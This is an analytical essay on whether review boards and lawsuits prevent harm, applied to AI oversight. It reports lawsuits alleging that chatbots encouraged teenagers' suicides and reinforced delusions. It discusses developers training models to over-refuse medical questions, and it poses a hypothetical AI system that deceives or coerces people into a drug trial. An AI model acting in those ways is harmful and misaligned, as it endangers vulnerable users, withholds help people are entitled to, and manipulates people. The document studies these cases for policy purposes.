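After Pronovost's team published its results in 2006, a reader complained to the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees review boards, that no board had reviewed the study, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. In July 2007 OHRP (2007) concluded that Hopkins had wrongly used an exemption for research on existing records, because the study had changed how hospitals treated patients and had collected new data. Both the patients and the staff counted as research subjects, so the researchers should have obtained their consent or a formal waiver. By November, Michigan's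 hospital association had told its members to suspend the project until boards approved it, as OHRP (2007) acknowledged in a second letter.

Gawande (2007) attacked the decision in *A Lifesaving Checklist*, published in the New York Times on December 30. OHRP replied in January that it had never stopped hospitals from using the checklist to care for patients. On February 14, OHRP (2008) closed the case after deciding that the hospitals were no longer doing research on people and needed no approval. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent.

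The hospitals had used the checklist to save about 1,500 lives, and the team had published its results, before anyone complained. Alexander's review wrongly says that OHRP stopped the study partway through and that the study found the checklist had saved those lives only after it resumed. The suspension stopped the hospitals from collecting data, but they could apparently keep taking the same precautions as part of ordinary care, according to Relias Media's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down*. Gawande says that Hopkins also had to halt plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island. If the dispute led to deaths, they were probably in those two states, but nobody has produced a good estimate of the number.

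The regulators still handled this case badly. They spent seven months on a low-risk study for which, by their own account, a board could probably have waived consent. But the case is poor evidence that review kills people on a large scale.

### What boards find when they read the same study

A better test of reviewers is to give the same proposal to several of them, which happens when a study runs at many sites that each have their own board. Hyman describes a study of 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The study was only observational, but its staff spent about 4,700 hours on the approval process. The fastest approval took 52 days and the slowest took 798.

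In another comparison that Hyman cites, 31 boards required full review of a study designed to qualify for quick review, one exempted it, and another rejected it. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* retells an example from *The Censor's Hand*, Schneider's 2015 book calling for the abolition of IRBs, in which one board thought it too dangerous to give study participants extra vitamin A and another thought it too dangerous to withhold it.

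Pacific Standard's reviewer defends some of this variation as flexibility, because communities can reasonably weigh risks differently. Differences in how they weigh risks might explain why one board wants a stricter consent form than another, but they hardly explain the vitamin A case, where at least one board must have misjudged the danger.

One experiment directly tested how often boards miss real problems, which disagreement alone doesn't show. Researchers wrote three deliberately flawed medical proposals and sent them to 32 boards at major universities, 22 of which took part. On the whole, the boards did not find the flaws, and one of the researchers said that some of the changes the boards suggested would have made bad studies worse. Three proposals is a small sample, but the experiment comes closer to measuring what boards catch than anything else in the debate.

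Boards seem to put much of their effort into consent forms. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half they never compared the risks of the research with its benefits. In about a fifth of the reviews of research with more than minimal risk, the board did not discuss ways to reduce that risk.

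The expense and burden of review are harder to measure. A 2005 study of 63 academic medical centres found that the median centre spent $742,000 a year on its boards. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a survey of the evidence, concludes that boards do burden researchers but that the data are too thin to show how much. The evidence is clearer for research at many sites, where separate reviews duplicate work.

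### Why a board might grow stricter

Hyman argues that boards are cautious because they are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful study than for blocking a useful one. If a board approves a study and a participant dies, reporters write about the death, lawyers sue and regulators may suspend all research at the university. If the board blocks a study that would have led to a cure, the patients who needed the cure never find out. The researcher knows the study was blocked but has good reason to keep quiet, because the next study will need the same board's approval.

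Suppose a harmful study does society 100 units of harm and a beneficial study does it 50 units of good. A board that approves a harmful study loses 100 units itself. It gets no credit for approving a beneficial study, and if it refuses one, it loses only 1 unit, from the researcher's complaints.

| Decision | Harmful study: society | Harmful study: board | Beneficial study: society | Beneficial study: board |
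|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −100 | −100 | +50 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Society gains on average from any study whose chance of causing harm is below one in three, but the board does better to refuse unless that chance is below about 1%. If the chance is 10%, society gains an average of 35 from approval, but the board expects to lose 10 from approving and only 0.9 from refusing.

A scandal makes the board even stricter. If regulators start suspending whole universities, and this raises the board's loss from a wrongful approval from 100 to 1,000, the board will refuse anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. Hyman calls this a one-way ratchet, because the people who lose from wrongful refusals rarely know enough to push back.

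Drug regulators face similar incentives. Hyman quotes Henry Miller, who led the Food and Drug Administration team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, though the average review then took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look terrible if anything went wrong.

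The table predicts many more refusals than boards make. A medical researcher who submits a project about once a month wrote in reply to Alexander's review that no board had ever rejected one or required a significant change. Boards can protect themselves more easily by approving a study and adding another page to the consent form, which they can then show to an inspector or a court. Fear of blame gives a board a much stronger reason to keep good records than to find a danger that nobody else has noticed. This would explain why the boards in the flawed-proposal experiment could be fussy and still miss the flaws.

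Regulators can also loosen review requirements. OHRP closed the checklist case less than seven weeks after Gawande's article, and in 2018 the government exempted some low-risk psychology studies from many requirements. But Gawande could point to lives the programme had already saved, and hardly anyone can offer such evidence for a study that a board stopped before it began.

### The case for the boards

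Hyman writes that there is "no empirical evidence" that IRBs have any benefit. This doesn't prove that they have none, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. Whitney could find only five people in about 25 years who died unexpectedly because they took part in research, and no real sign that such deaths were more common before the crackdown of 1998. This is fair evidence that the stricter boards were no better at preventing deaths than the earlier ones. But it compares strict boards with milder ones, so we can learn little from it about what would happen without any boards.

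The deaths may be few because review works. Pacific Standard's reviewer points out that Schneider assumes researchers design studies to minimise risk, without asking whether they do so because a board will read the design. A researcher who expects questions about a dangerous procedure may drop it before writing anything down. The researcher who had never had a project rejected similarly suggested that approvals might come easily because the team always thought about consent when designing a study.

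Both sides also cite the case of Dan Markingson, a young man with a psychotic illness who died by suicide in 2004 while enrolled in a trial of antipsychotic drugs. According to Pacific Standard, the researchers had pressured him into taking part, and warnings that he was getting worse had no effect. A board had reviewed the trial, so his death shows that approval does not guarantee safety. Pacific Standard's reviewer concludes that the trial needed more and better review. The failure does seem to have come after approval, when someone with the power to intervene needed to heed the warnings.

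Boards can give participants someone to complain to. People who fill in academic surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, told Alexander that researchers sometimes refuse to pay for finished work and that Amazon will not mediate. Some had found that complaining to the researcher's IRB, or even mentioning that they might, settled the dispute. A university could provide this benefit through a complaints office, without requiring research to be approved in advance.

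The philosopher Alex John London makes a more ambitious defence of the boards in *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight* (2012). Critics often accuse them of paternalism, of protecting adults from risks they would willingly take. London argues that advance review is justified even if nobody needs that protection. He draws on two ideas from economics. The first is the overuse of a shared resource, in this case the public's trust. A researcher may gain by abusing volunteers, but other researchers then find it harder to recruit. The second is the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad become wary of them all.

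Review can solve both problems if it reliably separates good studies from bad ones. The Living Library, summarising London's later book, calls this "credible assurance" that research respects the people who take part. The critics' estimates of lives lost leave out this benefit. If people lost trust in research and recruitment collapsed, every trial would slow down, including trials of life-saving drugs. But if boards usually miss serious flaws, as the experiment with three proposals suggests, volunteers trust them too much.

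According to *The Misregulation of Research?* (Resnik, 2015), Schneider would rely on professional self-regulation and lawsuits instead of review boards. Whitney wrote in 2012 that abolishing the boards was the logical response if the critics were right about costs and benefits, but his later book asks only for a return to the boards as they were before 1998.

Annas agrees with Schneider that boards should leave surveys and interviews with adults alone, and he wants them to concentrate on dangerous research. He would also turn OHRP into an independent agency that hears appeals and publishes its reasons. Boards would meet in public, and most of their members would come from outside research. These changes address the incentives in the table. A researcher could challenge a refusal, and patients could find out what a board had stopped. Written decisions would also give boards in different cities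 precedents to follow.

### Sixty years with almost no measurements

Neither side can settle the argument because hardly anyone has measured the boards' results. Hunter quotes a 1975 complaint that nobody had properly evaluated the system since its introduction in 1966. Decades later, Christine Grady of the National Institutes of Health and her colleague Abbott reviewed the published research on IRBs. Grady told CenterWatch, in *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, that they found 45 studies, none of which tried to measure how effective the boards were.

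*Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) likewise argues that studies of how long reviews take, or how often boards agree, cannot show whether participants are safer or better treated unless someone also collects data on the participants.

Whitney calls the field a "largely data-free zone". There is no national record of the proposals that boards have rejected, and he knows of no board that tracks how many abusive studies it has stopped. A board may be proud of a particular refusal, but it decides in private, so outsiders cannot check whether it was right.

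It is hard to tell whether review boards prevent harm, partly because prevented injuries can't be counted, as researchers at the University of Pennsylvania point out. Hunter adds that people may disagree about whether a board was right even when they have all the facts. When a New Zealand committee demanded more changes to an international study than committees elsewhere, it may have been overzealous, or it may have been the only one to notice the risks. Hunter's best evidence of benefit comes from the letters in which committees explain their decisions. These letters show that committees do identify harms, but mostly minor ones.

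The Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither of the federal agencies overseeing the roughly 2,300 US boards had assessed how well the boards protect people. The Office for Human Research Protections aims to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the Food and Drug Administration averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. These inspections check whether boards follow the rules.

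GAO recommended that the agencies find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness, such as sending them mock proposals or surveying participants. Officials held several meetings, but according to a summary of one from HHS, the federal health department, "we do not yet know how to judge" effectiveness. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although the department adopted no new measure.

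### What should carry over to AI

Any AI reviewer with the power to stop a release would probably face the same lopsided blame. Its officials can expect congressional hearings if they approve a model that someone later uses to shut down a hospital, but if they block a model that would have helped doctors, the patients will probably never know. The pressure on an AI reviewer may be less one-sided, though, because a frontier developer can complain much more effectively than a university scientist.

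AI reviewers could also drift towards paperwork if inspectors judge them by whether their files are complete. Governments could avoid some of this by testing reviewers from the start. They could plant a known fault in a model, send copies to several reviewers and see which ones find it, much as the researchers did with their three flawed proposals. This should be easier for AI than for medicine, because every reviewer can examine an identical copy and no patient is at risk.

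Such tests would also show whether reviewers agree. If the private verifiers in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts disagree as much as medical boards do, developers may be able to choose a lenient one.

Approving a study in advance is also a poor substitute for monitoring it afterwards. A clinical researcher who replied to Alexander described a liver study that one site's local board took six months longer than most others to approve. The doctor in charge at that site then ignored patients' blood tests for months, including one critical result. When the site reported this, the board acknowledged receipt and did nothing more. A regulator that spent months examining an AI model before release and then didn't act on incident reports would make the same mistake.

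Delays from seeking consent, by contrast, are mostly specific to medicine. Consent accounted for most of the lost time in both ISIS-2 and SUPPORT, and reviewing an AI model before release does not normally require consent from thousands of patients. The ISIS-2 figure of 6,538 deaths therefore should not be used to predict how much harm AI review would cause.

People could still die waiting for a model, and Whitney and Schneider's formula helps show when. The harm from delay depends on how much better the new model is than what people already have and how many of them would switch. If three companies sell similar medical assistants and a reviewer delays a fourth company's by two months, patients lose very little, even if that company loses a lot of money. Delaying the first model that could find treatments for a common disease would be much more like delaying ISIS-2.

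The largest difference may be who gets hurt by a wrongful approval. A medical study mostly endangers the people who take part. In a 2006 British trial of the antibody TGN1412, all six volunteers who received the drug became critically ill, but nobody else did. An AI model that helps to spread a disease or disable a power grid could harm millions of people who never used it.

That changes what counts as too strict. In the table, society should accept a risk of up to one in three, but the board accepts no more than about 1%. If the harm to society from a wrongful approval were 5,000 instead of 100, society's limit would also fall to about 1%. A reviewer with a medical board's bias would then set roughly the right limit, provided it could tell a 1% risk from a 10% one.

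## Does the threat of lawsuits prevent harm?

Researchers have studied the effect of lawsuits on safety much more thoroughly than the effect of review boards. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, because states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, which lets economists compare patients before and after each change. There is much less evidence on AI. Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, and as of early December 2026 none of their cases appears to have reached a jury.

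### Malpractice law and the quality of care

A doctor who negligently injures a patient will probably not be sued. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records from New York with legal claims. It found 280 patients injured by negligence, only eight of whom had sued. After adjustment for how the records were sampled, the share who sued was about 1.5%. A developer with the same odds of being sued would be unlikely to pay for the $2 million filter from the earlier example, because it would save only $60,000 in expected damages.

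Doctors may still respond to the law. American courts used to judge a doctor by the customs of other local doctors. Many states later switched to a national standard, which asked more of doctors in places where care had lagged. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) compared states that switched with states that did not, using measures such as deaths in hospital and avoidable admissions. Care seemed to improve where the new standard was more demanding. They found no sign that care got worse where the new standard was more lenient, or where states capped damages for pain and suffering.

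This finding counts against the usual argument for liability, which assumes that people take more care when they expect to pay more. In this study, the legal standard of care seemed to influence doctors more than the damages they could face. Insurance may explain part of the result, since malpractice insurers pay most awards and rarely charge a doctor much more after a single claim. A frontier developer that pays its own damages might care more about their size.

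Zabinski and Black (2022) reached a different conclusion about caps in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. In five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005, preventable hospital complications rose gradually relative to states with no new cap. A gradual rise would make sense if hospitals had paid for training and extra checks partly because they feared lawsuits, then let them lapse after the caps.

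Liability probably prevents some careless medical treatment, although the effect is modest and researchers disagree about how it works. If it works mainly because doctors learn from it what the law expects, it will prevent less harm from AI at first. Medicine has textbooks, specialist societies and thousands of doctors who can testify about normal practice. A court deciding what a careful frontier developer would have done has about five companies to compare, and they may all have skipped the same precaution.

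### The dispute over product liability

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits may do more harm than good for many widely sold products. Companies already have reasons to make such products safe, because customers avoid brands with a bad safety record and regulators can punish violations. Many victims also have insurance that pays their medical bills. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine, and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made any of them safer.

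They weigh these doubtful benefits against a large cost. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides and the courts spend roughly another dollar on the case. If victims of a faulty heater collect $10 million, the lawsuits cost about another $10 million. If insurance would have compensated the victims anyway, the lawsuits are worthwhile only if they prevent more than $10 million of harm.

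Goldberg and Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had drawn a broad conclusion from a few old studies and trusted markets and regulators too much. Customers can punish a dangerous brand only if they know about the danger, and they often learn about it from a lawsuit. Goldberg and Zipursky also objected to treating product liability only as a way to prevent accidents. In their view, someone whom a company has wronged is entitled to hold it to account, even if that makes future customers no safer.

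Polinsky and Shavell's doubts apply better to some AI cases than to others. A popular chatbot has a famous brand to protect, and reporters watch it closely. But American regulators do not have to approve it, so it largely lacks the regulation that Polinsky and Shavell's argument partly relies on. Their argument is weakest for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the stranger never chose the product and cannot punish its maker by switching to another.

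Lawsuits can also stop companies from selling useful things. Galasso and Luo (2022) studied an example in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* A small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases, but only after years of expensive litigation. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. New patents for implants then fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

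Suppliers of implant materials had little reason to stay in the market, since implants were a tiny part of their business. An AI developer that earns $10,000 a year from a medical start-up using its model, and could face a $50 million claim if the start-up's app injures someone, may likewise refuse medical customers. Congress protected the implant suppliers from most injury suits in 1998, and a legislature could similarly protect companies that supply parts of an AI product without controlling its design.

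In contrast, an earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found that when states limited doctors' liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients sue most often. A surgeon who fears a lawsuit has more reason to buy a device that makes mistakes less likely. Rogers' finding that device injuries did not rise under lighter review and greater exposure to lawsuits fits this pattern. Liability therefore seems to encourage inventions that reduce risk, but also to drive away suppliers who bear much of the risk and earn little of the profit.

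### When research participants sue

Research on people is a useful test because subjects could sue before review boards existed. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study sued in 1973 and settled for about $10 million the next year. The threat of a lawsuit had not stopped the study, presumably because the researchers did not expect men who thought they were receiving treatment to sue.

Participants today know more, but they still seldom win in court. Underhill (2019) writes in *Righting Research Wrongs* that American courts have recognised claims over physical injuries, careless study design and inadequate consent. However, large groups of participants cannot sue at all, including many in studies abroad or in the federal government's own research. Those who can sue often struggle to prove their case. Many were already ill, so the disease may explain the injury as well as the experiment does,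 and they usually signed a form warning them of risks. Federal rules do not require anyone to compensate injured participants.

Underhill interviewed staff at 30 hospitals and universities to find out what happens to complaints instead. Review boards handle most of them. A board may take the first phone call, investigate, mediate and decide on a remedy. Staff wanted to treat people courteously and hear them out, but Underhill doubts that the process is neutral, because most board members work for the institution the complaint is about. Appeals also favour one side, and few participants use the process. Underhill suggests compensating participants for physical injuries and letting an outsider give an advisory opinion.

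The best-known lawsuit followed the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disease, in a 1999 gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Institutional Review Board Liability for Adverse Outcomes* (Onixt and Sterling, 2009), the lead researcher stood to profit from the treatment, the team had not reported earlier bad reactions, and Gelsinger did not qualify for the trial. His family sued in September 2000 and settled within two months for an undisclosed sum.

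That was fast, but regulators had already acted. The Food and Drug Administration stopped the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and by the time the family sued, the university had already decided that the institute would no longer run trials on people. The lawsuit may have frightened other universities, but it did not cause the main changes at Pennsylvania.

Something similar happened in Tulsa, where participants in a cancer vaccine study sued the University of Oklahoma's lead investigator, university officials and every member of the review board in 2001. Their lawyer, Alan Milstein, said he named the members because federal regulators had already faulted the board. He told Relias Media's *IRB members face individual lawsuits* that the university settled the claims against the members. A federal court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether anyone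 had been careless. The board disbanded, but the regulators' criticism might have led to that even without the lawsuit.

Participants can therefore sue a board, but it is unclear exactly what a board owes them. Onixt and Sterling found that high-profile suits against boards since the early 1970s had either settled or ended without a ruling on the merits. Milstein, who also represented the Gelsinger family, sued individual board members in perhaps 10% to 20% of his cases. He said he would not sue members who had done their job diligently but reached a decision that later proved wrong.

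In *The Suitability of IRB Liability* (2005), Hoffman and Berg worried that if such suits became common, fear of being sued could make board members hard to recruit, since most are volunteers. Relias Media found one candidate who had already declined for that reason. Members who stayed might reject risky but valuable studies, or avoid voicing doubts in meetings because a lawyer could later quote them. Hoffman and Berg proposed sending every complaint to a federal agency before it could go to court, and protecting members who followed the rules and honestly believed their decision protected participants. A private firm that certifies AI models would probably ask for the same protection.

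This evidence counts against Schneider's proposal to replace review boards with lawsuits and professional self-regulation. In both Pennsylvania and Tulsa, much of the response came from federal officials enforcing research rules before a lawyer filed anything. If Congress abolished the boards and left the law of research injuries as it is, participants would lose the main place where they can complain and gain no new right to compensation. Schneider's supporters could reply that courts have had little reason to develop this law while boards exist. That may be true, but a legislature could guarantee compensation first and then see whether the boards were still needed.

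### The suits against AI companies

The first prominent case came from Florida, where 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

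Hilbert points out that this line is hard to draw when the words themselves cause the harm. A court could easily call a missing age check a design defect, but it is less clear how it would classify a sentence that encourages a teenager to die. The parties settled around the turn of 2026, on undisclosed terms and without a trial, so no higher court reviewed the distinction.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his suicide coach. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had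 described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT, which may be impossible to know.

Other families also sued, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to hurt themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a judge grouped about a dozen of these cases, including the Raines', at the end of January 2026 and paused them until a trial judge took over. The new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, nearly a year after the Raines sued. More cases have followed, including one filed in October by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, over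 his son's death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to Court in San Francisco* describes the proceedings on December 1.

Some of the suits concern violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The state case over their deaths is part of the San Francisco group, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a second case continue alongside it. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that defense, developers will face much less legal risk from users' victims than from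 users' families.

| Case | Harm | Time since the harm | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide, February 2024 | About two years, to settlement | Settled without a trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide, April 2025 | 20 months so far | Coordinated with similar cases |
| Suits over the Soelberg deaths | Murder and suicide, August 2025 | 16 months so far | State and federal cases both allowed to continue |
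| Suit over the Florida State University shooting | Mass shooting, April 2025 | 20 months so far | OpenAI asked the court to dismiss it |

Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported a similar claim in November. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini model, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, coached her in planning suicide.

State governments can sue without waiting for a family to do so. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main claim as false advertising, because OpenAI allegedly made false promises to parents and others that ChatGPT was safe. The states also object to how the company collects children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing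 of autonomous agents. An attorney general can often win a case about deceptive claims without proving that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case.

Social media lawsuits give some idea of how long this could take. In a suit filed in 2023, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her. Hers was the first of thousands of similar cases to reach a jury, and the verdict took about three years. Hilbert reports that the jury awarded both compensation and punitive damages. Meta then settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix see the new suits against OpenAI as an attempt to repeat that success.

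Delay weakens the threat even if the victim eventually wins. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $6.2 million today to pay $10 million in five years. For a start-up that discounts future payments at 30% a year, the same payment is equivalent to about $2.7 million today. Courts sometimes add interest, which reduces this effect. The product may also be withdrawn before a case ends. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, when his parents' case did not yet have a trial judge.

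Courts can move quickly when someone asks for an order instead of money, but such an order can prevent harm only when a potential victim knows who is dangerous. In April 2026 a woman who said she was in danger from her former boyfriend sued OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before the suit, as soon as it learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

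### What changed after families sued

Both companies changed their products soon after families sued. Within about a day of Garcia's filing, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a clearer reminder that its characters were not real people. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It launched parental controls about a month later, and in October 2025 it reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

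The timing suggests that the suits had some effect. OpenAI may already have been working on parental controls, since they take time to build, but a lawsuit would have given it a good reason to finish them. The families also released information that the companies had not. The Raines' complaint quoted their son's conversations at length, which gave reporters and legislators something more specific than a general worry about chatbots.

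It is harder to show that the companies acted because they expected to pay damages. Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already added reminders to take breaks and promised to get better at recognising distress. Conway's ruling clearly increased Character.AI's legal risk, but the company announced its ban on minors five months later. By then the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off them the day before the announcement. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban.

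Publicity can change products without court action. In late 2009, reporters revealed that some American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2021) compares radiation devices with other medical devices and finds that companies then patented more ways to reduce the dose and brought more new products to market. Lawsuits also followed the accidents, so the study does not perfectly isolate the effect of publicity, but Galasso and Luo attribute the change mainly to worried customers.

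Lawsuits most likely brought the facts to light, while the public and regulators applied much of the pressure that led to the chatbot changes. If so, lawsuits would do less to prevent other kinds of harm. A family's lawsuit over a teenager's death makes national news the day it is filed, but a warehouse company's lawsuit over deleted bookings would probably get a brief mention in a trade magazine at most, so the developer would have little to fear beyond the damages.

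Nobody has shown how many injuries the changes prevented. OpenAI's figures describe the model's answers, and a better answer may not protect the person who reads it. A good study might compare teenagers' emergency visits before and after the ban on Character.AI, but many teenagers could have moved to another chatbot. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming high costs and potential legal liabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The proposed buyer will not receive minors' accounts.

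### Defensive paperwork

The fear of lawsuits produces the same long consent forms and pointless record-keeping that critics of review boards complain about. Doctors also order extra tests so they can later show a jury they were thorough. Frakes and Gruber (2019) estimated the cost of this habit in *Defensive Medicine*, using an unusual rule in the American military. Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over careless treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and so can soldiers who go to a civilian hospital. Base closures pushed many patients from military hospitals to civilian ones, which let Frakes and Gruber compare similar patients with and without the right to sue.

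Where patients could not sue, hospitals spent about 5% less on their care, with no measurable harm to their health. If that is right, some of the treatment doctors give under the threat of lawsuits protects only the doctor. Although the measures may have missed rare but serious mistakes, and Zabinski and Black's results suggest that liability does protect patients to some extent, the extra spending is large for a benefit that is hard to detect.

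Liability can also make review more bureaucratic. A university that expects a lawsuit wants its consent form to mention every risk, and it will press its review board to agree. Alexander defends the boards on the grounds that researchers need something to show a jury, which implies that part of the paperwork exists because of the jury. Abolishing the boards but keeping the lawsuits would therefore not get rid of the long forms, and the university's lawyers might well make them longer.

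AI developers have similar incentives. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which is the kind of evidence a defendant wants. It would be good evidence of care if those messages were likely to help, but a hotline number may do very little the hundredth time it appears. A developer that worries mostly about lawsuits could add the number to every sad conversation, because doing so is easy and looks good in court. Ending the conversation or alerting a parent might protect the user better, but it would also annoy customers and create disputes about privacy.

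A cautious developer could also train its model to refuse medical questions. People who then fail to recognise a stroke or an overdose will not sue, because they will not know what the model could have told them. Review boards can miss this harm too, but a developer loses customers when its model refuses too much. Competition should therefore limit defensive refusals more than anything limits a board's caution, although it does little to reduce warnings and disclaimers that customers can ignore.

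## Harms too large to pay for and harms that cannot be traced

Injured patients and the families suing OpenAI know whom to sue, and the defendants can probably pay. Victims of an AI catastrophe might have neither advantage. The threat of damages deters developers much less if the harm would exceed everything they own, or if nobody could tell which model caused it. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on liability.

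### A company can lose only what it owns

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. The developer is worth $500 billion, so a catastrophe would bankrupt it and leave $4.5 trillion unpaid. Its expected payment is therefore $50 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it could cause tends to take on activities that leave society worse off, and to spend too little on safety while carrying them out. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even when society would be better off without it.

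The AI developer would underspend in the same way. A precaution that halved the risk would save society $250 million a year, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million. Shavell found that this problem is smaller under negligence. If courts would require the precaution, a developer that took it would owe nothing and save its full expected liability of $50 million a year. That doubles the incentive, but it is still far too little if the precaution costs $100 million. The incentive also depends on a court knowing about the precaution, which Weil doubts will often happen with frontier AI.

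Weil gives a more extreme case in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). In it, a company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a model and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. The expected loss of $80 billion exceeds the expected gain of $50 billion, so society should refuse the bet. But a company worth $500 billion would count a one in a million chance of losing everything as an expected loss of $500,000.

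Executives may fear ruin more than this arithmetic implies, since they would lose their jobs and reputations, and in Weil's example their lives. But shareholders who own many companies can tolerate one bankruptcy, and some founders don't believe the danger is real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the reasons frontier developers may take too little care.

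### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) proposes using punitive damages to "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe. Developers would pay for it before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

For example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug might deceive or coerce people into joining because it cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly. A few hundred of them might fall ill and sue. The developer could afford to compensate them, but it could not have been confident beforehand that a model willing to deceive or coerce people would do nothing worse. Under Weil's proposal, the jury would add punitive damages for the disaster that the developer risked.

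In the $5 trillion example, the developer's expected payment is $450 million a year too low. Suppose an accident that reveals the same danger would cause $10 million in harm and has a 1 in 100 chance each year. To make up the $450 million a year on average, a court would have to award $45 billion in punitive damages when the accident happened. The developer could pay that, and it would then have about as much reason to prevent the catastrophe as society does.

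Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the general formula:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

Here *S* is the punitive award and *N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect damages, $450 million in the example. *C*ₚ is the harm to the person suing, $10 million, and *C*ₜ is all the collectible harm the developer should have expected to cause, which is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Dividing *C*ₚ by *C*ₜ gives 100, and multiplying that by *N* gives an award of $45 billion. The last fraction gives a larger share to accidents that are more closely connected to the catastrophe than average. An accident is closely connected if the precautions that would prevent it would also make the catastrophe less likely.

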